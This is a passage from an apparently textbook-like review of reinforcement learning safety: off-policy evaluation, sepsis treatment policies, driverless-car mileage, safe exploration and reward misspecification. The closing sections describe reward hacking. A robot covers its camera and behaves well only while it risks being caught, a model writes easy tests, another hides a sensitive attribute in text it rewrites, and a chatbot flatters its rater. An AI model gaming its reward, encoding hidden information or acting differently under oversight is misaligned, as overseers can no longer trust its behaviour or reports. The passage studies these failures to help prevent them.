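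In most problems the two policies visit states at different rates, and the evaluator must estimate the ratio of those rates without running the new policy. The method also needs data from the states the new policy would visit. If every sequence of choices leads to a different state, as in a branching tree, there are as many states as sequences and the exponential growth returns. *Adaptive Probe Design for Auditing AI Agents* (2026) applies state weighting to audits of AI agents, and warns that estimates are imprecise when the agent often enters situations that are rare in the data.

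### Lower bounds on the average return

To judge how bad a new policy could be, a developer needs more than an estimate of its return. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, calculate a number that the policy's expected return exceeds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. They tested the method on 100,000 runs of a simple task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. Each run had 20 steps, and they scaled returns to lie between 0 and 1.

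The average weighted return was 0.191. The largest in the data was about 316, but the largest possible was about 2.5 billion. Hoeffding's inequality depends on the largest possible value, so it gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for a quantity that can't be negative. Thomas and colleagues capped each weighted return, at around 100 in this case, and got a lower bound of 0.154 on the capped average. That bound is also valid for the real average, because a cap can only lower the average.

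That is precise enough to show that a new policy earns more than an old one that earns less than 0.154, but much too loose to show that accidents are rare. If the return were 1 for a safe run and 0 for a run with an accident, a developer would need a lower bound of 0.999 to show that accidents happen in fewer than one run in 1,000. The bound in the hill-climbing task was 0.037 below the average, even though the new policy had been chosen by adjusting the old one.

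Jiang and Li note that strict bounds are usually too pessimistic in practice, so researchers often assume that the average follows a normal distribution. The resulting intervals are narrower but not guaranteed, and they can be badly wrong when a few runs have very large weights.

### Problems that defeat every method

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) prove in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* that in some sequential problems every method, not just importance sampling, needs exponentially many observations, even under conditions that make one-step prediction easy. In these problems, the value of every policy is a weighted sum of d known features, and the data cover all the features as evenly as possible. The number of observations needed grows only polynomially with d for a single step, but at least in proportion to (d/2)^T over T steps. With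 20 features and ten steps, that is on the order of ten billion observations.

These problems have only two actions and a modest number of states. Evaluation is difficult because the evaluator estimates the value at each step from the estimated value at the next, and the error can grow by a constant factor each time. The result doesn't apply if the data closely resemble what the new policy would produce, or if the evaluator can make stronger assumptions about the value functions.

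The usual stronger assumption is Bellman completeness, which requires that putting any function from the chosen set into the right-hand side of the Bellman equation produces a function that is also in the set. Jiang and Xie explain that enlarging the set can make this less true, so a bigger neural network is not a dependable remedy. The standard methods also need a further set of functions to choose reliably between two candidate value functions, even if one is exactly right. A developer who has trained several evaluators with different settings may therefore have no sound way to decide which to use.

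### Learning cautiously from stored data

Offline reinforcement learning uses stored data to find a new policy as well as to evaluate one. Searching adds a risk, because a policy may look best only by chance. If 80% of 1,000 patients recovered on treatment A and all three patients recovered on treatment B, an algorithm that compares averages will choose B. A pessimistic algorithm compares lower confidence bounds, which are 76% for A and 29% for B using Hoeffding's inequality at 95% confidence, so it chooses A.

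*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) extends this idea to sequential problems. Its algorithm is value iteration with a penalty subtracted from each action's value, and the penalty is larger where the data are sparse. The paper proves that how far the learned policy falls short of the best one depends only on how well the data cover the situations the best policy would meet. In environments with a suitable linear structure, no algorithm can do much better.

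This doesn't make the learned policy safe in absolute terms. If doctors never tried the safest treatment, the algorithm can't learn about it. The penalties also require reliable estimates of uncertainty, which are hard to get from neural networks. Jiang and Xie note that the common substitutes invalidate the proof. A popular alternative penalizes a policy for departing from the recorded actions, but the usual penalty grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio, so it can still allow very large ratios.

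One variant, closer to what a hospital would want, compares each candidate policy with a reference policy, such as current practice, in every model of the environment that is consistent with the data. If the true environment is among those models, the selected policy's expected return is at least as high as the reference policy's. A hospital could then say that the new policy is no worse on average than its doctors, but not that it avoids a particular harm.

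### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn a treatment policy from hospital records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2018. For patients with sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, it recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that over 40% of patients with septic shock die in hospital, and that doctors still disagree about how to balance the two treatments.

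*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* describes how the system's developers trained it on the records of 17,083 intensive-care patients in Boston. They divided each patient's stay into four-hour blocks and assigned the patient in each block to one of 750 states. The system then learned a recommended dose of each treatment for every state.

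The main evidence of benefit was that patients died less often when their doctors' doses happened to match the system's. This doesn't show that the system's doses improve outcomes, because the doctors may have had good reasons to choose different doses for the patients who were more likely to die. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applied at the Point of Care*, a review, nevertheless took the evidence to suggest that such dosing improves outcomes far beyond what a clinician's lifetime of experience can achieve.

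For example, suppose 100 patients have identical records. A doctor at the bedside can see that 20 are much sicker, and gives them a high dose and the other 80 a low one. Half of the sicker patients die and a tenth of the others do, whatever the dose. If the system recommends the low dose for everyone, its advice will appear to save lives, because mortality is 10% among patients who got that dose and 50% among the rest, although following the advice would save nobody. More records of the same kind wouldn't correct this error.

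Jeter and colleagues challenged the claim in 2019 by examining the treatments the system proposed for individual patients, rather than average results. In guidelines for reinforcement learning in health care published the same year, Gottesman and colleagues asked whether the data included everything that had influenced the doctors' decisions, and how many of the patients were informative about the new policy. That number can be very small. If doctors had an even chance of agreeing with the system in each four-hour block, their doses would match its recommendations for three days in only one patient in 262,144.

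*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards and checked how often the system's suggestions would create them. The system made fewer hazardous suggestions than the doctors for three of the four. But the check used situations that had arisen under the doctors' treatment, and the system's own doses may lead to different ones. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations* used 24 patient scenarios to study how the system's suggestions affect doctors' prescriptions. Neither study measured whether patients treated on the system's advice are more likely to survive.

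Evaluation remains an open problem. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that learned sepsis policies still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". A more recent review, *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, observes that these methods assume no unrecorded influences on treatment, which is rarely true. It recommends treating most of their results as hypotheses and testing the systems prospectively, with safety as one of the outcomes, before they guide care.

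Programs that only predict sepsis are easier to check. According to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, an independent validation of the widely used Epic Sepsis Model found that it caught 33% of cases and that only 12% of its alarms were correct. The validators could establish this by comparing the alarms with patients' diagnoses, without changing anyone's treatment. It is harder to learn whether an alarm saves lives. For another warning system, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff acted on an alert within three hours, but the patients who got a quick response may have differed from the others in other ways.

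### How many miles are enough?

If stored data can't show whether a policy is safe, a developer can run it in the world and count failures. Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 how long this would take for driverless cars. Human drivers in the United States had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure its death rate to within 20%, a fleet would have to drive until about 96 deaths had occurred, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

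Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That nearly equals RAND's first figure, but it doesn't complete RAND's test, which requires no deaths. Waymo counts deaths together with serious injuries, and its figures imply about three such crashes, compared with about 58 expected for average human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause only about three deaths over that distance, so even a record of no deaths would be weak evidence of how much safer the cars were.

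Measuring the rate of a common event takes far fewer miles than measuring the rate of a rare one. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, so 800,000 miles without one would be enough to show that a car has a lower rate. This is why the evidence on injuries is strong.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Difference |
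|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

These comparisons are Waymo's own, and they depend on some adjustments. For instance, Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for crashes not reported to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found a large difference, with 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over about 50 million miles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026).

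The results apply to the places and conditions in which the cars drove. The cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and the human benchmark excludes freeways. The benchmark rate of injury crashes also differs between cities, at 6.71 per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so a good record in one city doesn't establish the rate in another.

### Must a changed policy be tested again?

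Waymo kept changing its software during the several years it took to accumulate its miles. Strictly speaking, miles driven by an old version are off-policy data about the new one. A developer can put a limit on how much the two versions' accident rates differ by showing that they nearly always act alike, but this limit is weak when accidents are rare.

If a new version would drive exactly like the old one on all but one trip in 1,000, the chance of a fatal crash per trip can rise by at most one in 1,000. Human driving results in about one death per 18 million trips, assuming trips average five miles, so an increase of that size would be about 18,000 times the human rate. To rule out a doubling of the human rate, the developer would have to show that the versions differ on fewer than one trip in 18 million, and few useful updates would meet that standard.

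Repeating the full road test isn't practical either. Quartz put Waymo's total at over 220 million miles at the end of March, so the fleet was adding about 50 million miles a quarter. At that pace, a new test of 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and the company would have to leave its software unchanged throughout. Waymo describes its crash data as retrospective validation. It bases the decision to deploy on a separate safety case, and Waymo (2026) refers to a formal safety review before the cars go on public roads. The good record of earlier versions is evidence that this process works, but it doesn't provide a statistical bound for the next version.

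### Simulators and the search for rare failures

A simulator lets developers run the new policy itself as often as they like without hurting anyone, so they don't need importance weights. Millions of runs may cost little. But the failure rate they measure is the policy's rate in the simulator, which may differ from its rate in the real world. If one fatal crash in every 100 million miles comes from a kind of event that the simulator leaves out, no amount of simulated driving will reveal it. Rare events are also harder to simulate accurately than common ones, because there are fewer data about them. Jiang and Xie add that accurate simulators are hard to build when the environment includes people, whose biology and psychology are difficult to model.

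Even in a perfect simulator, random testing finds rare failures slowly. In 2018, Uesato and colleagues developed an adversarial method to find them faster and tested it on simulated driving and a simulated humanoid. Earlier versions of an agent, saved during training, fail more often than the final one. The method uses those failures to train a second network to predict which starting situations are dangerous, then tests the final agent mainly in those situations. It found failures in minutes to hours, while random testing would have taken days.

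If an agent fails in one starting situation in 100,000, random testing needs 100,000 runs on average to find a failure. If the predictor picks out 1% of situations that contain 90% of the failures, testing only those finds a failure about every 1,100 runs. To estimate the overall failure rate, the tester multiplies the rate found in those situations by 0.01, because they make up only 1% of the total. Some tests must still cover the other 99%, or the estimate will leave out a tenth of the failures.

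This correction is a form of importance sampling, but it avoids the growth in variance that makes off-policy evaluation unreliable over many steps. The tester changes only the choice of starting situation and then runs the actual policy, so each run needs one ratio however many steps it has. The method works less well if the final agent fails for different reasons from its predecessors, since the predictor will then select the wrong situations to test. A search that finds no failures proves safety only if the tester can also bound the failure rate in the situations left out, or prove a property for every state in the simulator's model.

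## Can an agent learn what is dangerous without doing it?

A developer can test a finished policy before using it, but the policy of an agent that keeps learning in use is never finished. In the last section of their textbook, Sutton and Barto ask how such an agent can get enough experience to learn a good policy while keeping the probability of harm acceptably low. They point out that control engineers have long faced this problem with aircraft and chemical processes, and that their guarantees are never absolute because they depend on assumptions.

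### Two worlds that look the same

Suppose an agent has two buttons, A and B, and will act for T steps in one of two worlds. In the first world, pressing A on the first step brings a reward of 1 on every later step, and pressing B brings 0, whatever the agent does afterwards. In the second world, the buttons' effects are swapped. The agent cannot tell which world it is in before its first press.

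If the agent presses A with probability p, it falls into the trap with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. These add up to 1, so one of them is at least one half. A trapped agent loses a reward of 1 on each of the T − 1 remaining steps, so in one of the worlds the expected loss is at least (T − 1)/2. For 1,000 steps that is 499.5. A better algorithm wouldn't help, because the agent can learn which world it is in only by pressing a button.

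*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem. In a bandit problem with the same two buttons, a wrong first press reduces the agent's total reward by 1, and the agent then uses the other button for the rest of the run. The agent starts out equally ignorant in both problems, but it can correct its mistake only in the bandit problem.

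People can usually recognize real dangers before being harmed by them. They can identify a cliff without falling off it, and a doctor knows that ten times the usual dose is risky before anyone has taken it. Every method of safe exploration relies on some advance information of this kind, and its guarantee fails if that information is misleading.

### What standard regret bounds assume

Regret is the total reward the best policy would have earned from the start, minus what the agent earned. Theorists usually look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. If regret is √T, for example, it is 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and 1,000 over a million steps, or 0.001 per step. In the two-worlds problem, regret grows in proportion to T, so the average loss never shrinks.

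The usual proofs assume that traps don't exist or don't count. Plaut and colleagues describe three ways of doing this. Some proofs assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. Others assume that it returns to its starting point at the end of each episode. With a reset every ten steps, pressing the wrong button would reduce the agent's reward by 9, and only once. A third group compares the agent with the best policy from the agent's current state. An agent in the trap then counts as performing perfectly, because no action there would do better.

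Many of these algorithms favor whatever the agent has tried least. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) explains that an algorithm called R-MAX plans as if every insufficiently known action earned a bonus equal to the largest possible reward. This is efficient if the agent can recover from anything, but if there are traps, the bonus draws the agent into them.

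Slow-growing regret doesn't guarantee safety even without traps. If an accident lowers the reward by 1 and the regret over a million steps is at most 1,000, the bound still allows about 1,000 accidents.

### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies asymptotic optimality, a weaker standard than low regret. An agent meets this standard if, in every environment that a computer program could describe, it eventually acts as well as possible given the situation it is in by then. An agent can therefore meet it even after falling into a trap. The paper nevertheless proves that exploring enough to meet it is dangerous.

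The theorem by Cohen and colleagues applies to any event that the agent might bring about. With probability 1, the event either happens or becomes inaccessible, meaning that the agent no longer has recurring, recognizable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or unable to destroy itself. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world, such as an autopilot, would have to lose much of its normal ability before it could no longer destroy itself.

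The proof shows that an agent that has to be optimal in every environment must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it stopped trying one of them after n attempts. Some possible environment matches everything the agent has seen so far but gives the maximum reward forever after attempt n + 1. The agent can't rule out that environment, so it has to keep trying. The same applies to dangerous actions, and if each attempt has at least some fixed chance of destroying the agent, it will eventually be destroyed.

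The theorem assumes that no strategy in the real environment earns nearly the maximum reward forever, since an agent that found one could stop exploring. The three asymptotically optimal agents that Cohen and colleagues review try everything even without this assumption. The theorem sets no time limit for the destruction, so an agent might do useful work for a long time first. It also doesn't cover an agent that rules out some environments in advance, or one that eventually decides further exploration isn't worth the risk.

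Cohen and colleagues give an example of an agent that stops exploring. One action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, and the agent starts with a 50% belief that this step will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, and values scaled so that a reward of 1 on every step is worth 1, trying the second action once at the start is worth 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets 0, its belief that the action will never give a reward rises to 99%. Another try is then worth at most 0.46, so the agent keeps taking the first action and may miss a better reward forever. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly by jumping from high enough, and being bothered that he could never safely find out.

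### Staying able to return

Moldovan and Abbeel let an agent explore only places it can expect to return from. They call a policy δ-safe if a second policy, taking over at a random moment, can bring the agent back to its starting state with probability at least δ. Novice pilots of model helicopters follow a similar rule when they stay low enough to land safely at any moment.

The same return policy has to work in all the worlds that the agent considers possible. Suppose the agent is sure that a way home exists but doesn't know whether it goes left or up, and it can't undo a wrong turn. Each world has a return policy that works, but no single policy works in both. This is the two-worlds problem again, one step later, and the definition of δ-safety rules out entering such a situation.

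Deciding whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard in general, so probably no efficient method can do it for all large problems. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that their algorithm can check efficiently. This condition replaces the uncertain environment with its average and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty at each step. If a step always leads to the same place, but the agent thinks two places are equally likely, the penalty is 0.5. If the agent knows the probabilities of all the outcomes, the penalty is zero. The algorithm first finds the best way home from every state, then the most useful exploration policy that keeps the probability of return high enough. Every policy it accepts is δ-safe, but it may reject some safe ones. The algorithm could handle grids of up to 50 by 100 cells, and one experiment used Martian terrain.

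The probability δ is an average over the agent's beliefs about its environment, so the guarantee is wrong if those beliefs are wrong. A δ of 99% may also be too low for repeated use, because the chance of returning from all of 100 independent expeditions would be only 37%. An agent can also satisfy the definition while doing harm, as a delivery robot would if it knocked someone over and then drove back to its base.

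### Extending a known safe area

The method in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) requires each move to be both safe and reversible. The agent uses nearby measurements to predict the safety of places it hasn't visited. It makes these predictions with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that also estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. The agent treats a move as safe only when it is confident enough.

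This works if safety changes smoothly from place to place. Suppose a rover can handle slopes of up to 20 degrees, it measures 10 degrees where it stands, and the slope changes by at most 2 degrees per metre. All the ground within 5 metres is then safe, and the rover can go there, measure again and extend the safe area further. If the ground can drop away suddenly, the rover can't infer from its measurement that nearby ground is safe.

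The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a Mars rover, on terrain with a hill too steep to climb and a crater that the rover could enter but not leave. The rover explored over 80% of the area it could safely reach and stayed out of the crater. A version that didn't check whether the rover could return soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. A version that checked only whether the rover could return was also unsafe, because according to its model of the terrain, the rover could get from any place to any other. A rover that explored at random eventually attempted an unsafe action.

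### Declining to act

An agent with a safe fallback can use it whenever the alternative looks too risky. Several algorithms for constrained problems, in which the agent must keep a measured cost below a limit, rely on a fallback policy that stays below the limit by a known margin. Suppose the limit is an average cost of 1 per step, the fallback averages 0.6, and no action the agent tries can have a cost above 5. The agent can then explore on 9% of steps and still meet the limit, because 0.91 × 0.6 + 0.09 × 5 is just under 1. If the worst possible cost were a million, the agent could explore on only about one step in 2.5 million.

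*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) drops the assumption that losses are bounded. On each step, the agent sees a situation and either follows a policy it learned earlier or abstains. Abstaining gives a reward of 0 and doesn't show the agent what the policy would have earned. Following the policy gives a reward of at most 1 but can lose any amount. Liaw and Plaut assume that the policy does well in one fully familiar situation, and that its reward changes by at most L per unit of distance from there. If the reward is 0.5 in the familiar situation and L is 0.1, the agent can't lose anything within a distance of 5, but at a distance of 100 it could lose 9.5.

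Caution is provably necessary but not always sufficient. If very unfamiliar situations are common enough, an agent that always acts on the first step can have an infinite expected loss. But suppose a run has 1,000 steps, L is 1, and every situation is at a distance of 1,000. The policy might earn 1 on every step or lose 999 on every step. An agent that always abstains may miss a total reward of 1,000, while one that tries the policy even once may lose 999.

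Between these extremes, Liaw and Plaut's algorithm acts only within a trusted distance of the familiar situation, and only where its evidence doesn't already show that acting is harmful. The trusted distance increases with the length of the run. Regret then grows more slowly than T if the situations are i.i.d., which makes the problem a contextual bandit rather than a sequential one. The bound also worsens exponentially with the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The assumption that abstaining is safe may be the hardest to meet in practice. It is reasonable for a program that advises doctors, which can decline to give advice, but not for a car on a motorway, which can't safely stop driving whenever it is unsure.

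### Asking a mentor

In the two-worlds problem, a mentor who knows what the buttons do removes the danger by answering one question. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied how rarely an agent can ask for help and still be safe. In their model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the chance of getting through the whole run is the product of these probabilities. They therefore require the total risk the agent adds beyond the mentor's, not just the average per step, to approach zero as runs get longer.

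The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only by asking the mentor, who shows it the right action for the current situation. The main assumption, called local generalization, is that advice carries over to similar situations. Using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the two situations.

They first show that, in general, if an agent asks on a vanishing share of steps, its chance of catastrophe can approach certainty even when the mentor is perfectly safe. To prove this, they divide the possible situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't infer which one from the other sections. Suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, L is 1, and the agent asks 1,000 times. It has to guess in at least 90% of the sections, and about half of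 those guesses are wrong. A wrong action has an average risk of only one in 40,000, but the agent takes about 450,000 of them, so its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about one in 77,000.

The positive result requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension. For a choice between two actions, it is the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy matching every possible combination of actions. For example, the class of rules "brake if the obstacle is closer than d metres", where d can be any distance, has a VC dimension of 1. If the VC dimension is finite and the situations aren't too concentrated in a few places, both the added risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor a question approach zero. The same result holds even if an adversary chooses the situations, as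 long as the class has a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter requirement.

The algorithm combines ordinary learning with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. Choose an action with a standard learning method, which asks the mentor at random now and then.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the agent asked because it was on unfamiliar ground and the mentor took that same action.
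3. If none is similar enough, ask the mentor. Otherwise, take the action.

The learning limits how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the check limits how much risk each disagreement can add.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could also earn a high reward in an environment with traps and no resets. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues proves that it can. The proof compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state and then acts independently, so falling into a trap counts against the agent even if it then does the best it can there. A single departure from the mentor's policy can lose the agent all the reward from the rest of the run, like the wrong turn over a cliff in the analysis of DAgger. Regret is therefore at most about T times the total added risk. Because that risk shrinks as T increases, regret grows more slowly than T.

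It grows only slightly more slowly, however. If n numbers describe the state, regret and the number of questions both grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent has to run for 10⁸ steps before it asks its mentor on only 1% of them when n is 1, and for 10⁴⁴ steps when n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that starting with recorded data would help, since the agent wouldn't have to ask about every kind of situation. The proof also requires the agent to observe the full state and measure perfectly how similar states are, and the agent is only about as safe as its mentor.

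### Experiments with traps and costs

In 2019, OpenAI released Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots move around obstacles and hazards. It records a cost separately from the reward, and OpenAI recommended reporting the average cost over all of training as well as the finished policy's cost. The cost during training matters because an agent can meet a limit on average cost and still do a lot of damage while it learns. If the limit is 25 units of cost per episode, an agent that averages exactly 25 over 10,000 training episodes incurs 250,000 units.

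Cohen and colleagues tested exploration with permanent traps on a 10-by-10 grid. Each cell had a 20% chance of containing a trap, and an agent that entered one received a reward of −30 on every later step. Their agent, Mentee, is more likely to hand control to a mentor when it expects to learn more that way. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee earned more than its mentor and more than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed over control on about 7% of steps. Cohen and colleagues prove that this share approaches zero and that Mentee eventually does at least as well as its mentor, but they don't prove that Mentee is safe. It could still misjudge an unfamiliar action and destroy itself while acting on its own.

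Recognizing unfamiliar situations is harder when an agent has no ready-made measure of similarity. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* describes a 2026 experiment that tested this in the video game CoinRun. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent ran past it to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a mentor for the rest of a level, and compared several rules for deciding when to do so.

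Established methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs did no better than deciding at random at the start of each level whether to ask for help. Two simple rules did best. The first was to ask when the agent's most probable action had a low probability, and the second was to ask with a fixed probability on every step. Plaut explains that the second rule works because an agent that has spent a long time on a level has probably missed the coin, and because running to the wall does no harm in CoinRun. If reaching the wall killed the agent, it would often ask for help too late.

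## What happens when the reward is wrong and the agent plans ahead?

An agent can explore safely and still learn the wrong behavior if its reward doesn't match what its designer wants. A supervised learner has a similar problem when its labels are wrong. The problem is worse for an agent that plans ahead, because its planning can lead it to the situations where the reward is most wrong.

### Can a single number express any goal?

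The reward hypothesis is that a total of rewards can express any goal. Murphy notes that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022), Bowling and colleagues work out which conditions a person's preferences must meet for a reward to express them, but neither confirm nor refute the hypothesis.

Four of the conditions come from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. The person must be able to compare any two prospects, and their preferences must not be circular. Mixing each of two prospects with the same third one, in the same proportions, must not reverse the person's preference between them. No outcome may be so bad that any chance of it, however small, outweighs every gain.

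The fifth condition concerns time. Let t be one step of experience, and let A and B be two ways the experience might continue. Without discounting, the person must be indifferent between two coin tosses. The first is between "t, then A" and "B alone", and the second is between "t, then B" and "A alone". If rewards add up, both tosses have the same expected total. But suppose t is the first week of an antibiotic course, A is the second week, and B is a week without treatment. The first toss gives an even chance of a full course, while the second never gives more than half of one, so a patient would prefer the first. A reward can express that preference only if the record of the second week also shows whether the patient took the drug in the first.

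*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that a reward can't express goals that are incomparable or incommensurable. For example, a hospital might refuse to increase the risk of death at all, no matter how much comfort would improve. No finite penalty for a death can enforce this rule, because a small enough increase in risk would still be worth taking for more comfort. The hospital would need a constraint as well as a reward.

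Some simple goals also can't be expressed by a reward that depends only on the current state and action, as *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves. The paper also gives efficient algorithms that find a suitable reward when one exists. For example, suppose a robot regularly drives through two corridors and must keep to the same side in both, left or right. The acceptable policies are left-left and right-right. Their combined reward always equals that of the unacceptable policies, left-right and right-left, so the acceptable policies can't both score higher than both unacceptable ones. The designer can solve this by adding the side the robot last used to its state.

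### Rewarding the means instead of the goal

Most reward mistakes are more ordinary than this. Sutton and Barto warn against rewarding a chess program for taking pieces, because it might find a way to take them even if that loses the game. They recommend rewarding it only for winning. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy describe the general error in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. People who write or teach a reward often reward the steps they believe lead to the goal, and the agent then pursues those steps for their own sake.

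In 2016 OpenAI described an example from the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress around it. The trained agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the agent scored about 20% more than human players on average.

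A designer can reward progress without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell showed in 1999 that it is safe to add a reward of the form

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where Φ is any score for a state, set to zero once the game is over. In chess, Φ could be the agent's lead in pieces. With γ = 1, the agent gains a point for taking a pawn, loses a point for losing one, and gives back whatever lead it has when the game ends. These extra rewards add up to zero in every game, so they can speed up learning but can't make it worthwhile to lose. The method doesn't help if the underlying reward is wrong.

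### A small flaw and a longer view

Suppose 1% of the labels in a training set are wrong. A predictor that learns them perfectly gives wrong answers on about 1% of its cases, and it can't make those cases more common. If a reward is wrong in 1% of states, an agent that can reach those states may spend nearly all its time in them.

For example, a cleaning robot gets its reward from a ceiling camera that rates how tidy the office looks. People keep making a mess, so cleaning earns a reward of 1 per step. The robot can also use one step to cover the camera with a cloth. The camera then detects no mess and gives a reward of 2 on every later step, while the robot does nothing.

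| Plan | First reward | Later rewards | Return with γ = 0.9 | Useful cleaning, discounted the same way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep cleaning | 1 | 1 per step | 10 | 10 |
| Cover the camera, then rest | 0 | 2 per step | 18 | 0 |

A robot that considers only the next reward cleans, since 1 is more than 0. A robot that has the same flawed reward but plans ahead with γ = 0.9 covers the camera and does no useful work. The same is true for any γ above 0.5.

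More elaborate exploits become worthwhile as the agent looks further ahead. If covering the camera takes k steps without reward, the exploit is worthwhile when 2γᵏ is greater than 1. This holds for up to 6 steps with γ = 0.9, 68 with γ = 0.99, and 692 with γ = 0.999. In the last case, a designer who watched the robot for its first 500 steps might see only preparations with no obvious purpose.

Supervision can change which plan is better. If covering the camera takes one step and γ is 0.9, cleaning is the better plan when the chance that someone catches the robot and switches it off is more than 44%. The robot then cleans only because of that chance, and a designer who judged it by its cleaning would see no sign that the reward was wrong.

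A short-sighted agent can also exploit a flaw in the reward if a single action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters the person rating its answer. Short-sightedness can also hurt performance, as it did for the can-collecting robot that never recharged its battery.

### Approval in place of future reward

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, try to keep the benefits of foresight without letting the agent discover long exploits. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An overseer looks at each action and estimates how useful it will be in the long run. Training then makes the agent maximize

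immediate reward + overseer's approval

for each step separately. Later rewards have no influence on the training of earlier actions.

For example, when the can-collecting robot's battery is low, waiting earns 1 and recharging earns 0. If the overseer knows that a full battery is useful and gives recharging at least 1.1 more approval than waiting, the robot recharges. The cleaning robot would get nothing for covering its camera unless the overseer thought that was a good idea, because the later rewards of 2 no longer count towards that action. The overseer can prevent this exploit without recognizing it, as long as they don't approve of the first step towards it.

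Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three environments. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for passing its own tests, taught it to write tests that were easy to pass, and its programs got worse. With MONA, approval for the tests depended on their quality, and the later reward for passing them didn't affect how the model wrote them. The model earned less of the original reward, but more of its programs were correct.

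In the second environment, the model had to rewrite a loan application without a sensitive attribute, then decide on the loan from the rewritten version. The reward was based on biased past decisions, so knowing the attribute helped the model get a higher reward. Ordinary training taught the model to hide the attribute in the wording of the rewrite and use it when making the decision. MONA removed this incentive because the reward for the decision didn't count toward the rewriting step.

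The third was a grid in which an agent was supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera would end the episode once it detected a box there. The ordinary agent blocked the camera's view with a box and then pushed more than one into the hole, while the MONA agent pushed in only one.

MONA's drawback is that the agent can only be as far-sighted as its overseer. An agent that learns from final results can discover a Go move whose value nobody sees until fifty moves later, but MONA wouldn't reinforce that move unless the overseer saw some merit in it at the time. The overseer must also base approval on a forecast, before seeing the outcome. If the overseer waits to see how things turn out and then approves whatever led to a high reward, the agent again has an incentive to pursue multi-step exploits. MONA also doesn't prevent exploits that take a single step, including ones that deceive the overseer.

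### Changing the people who supply the reward

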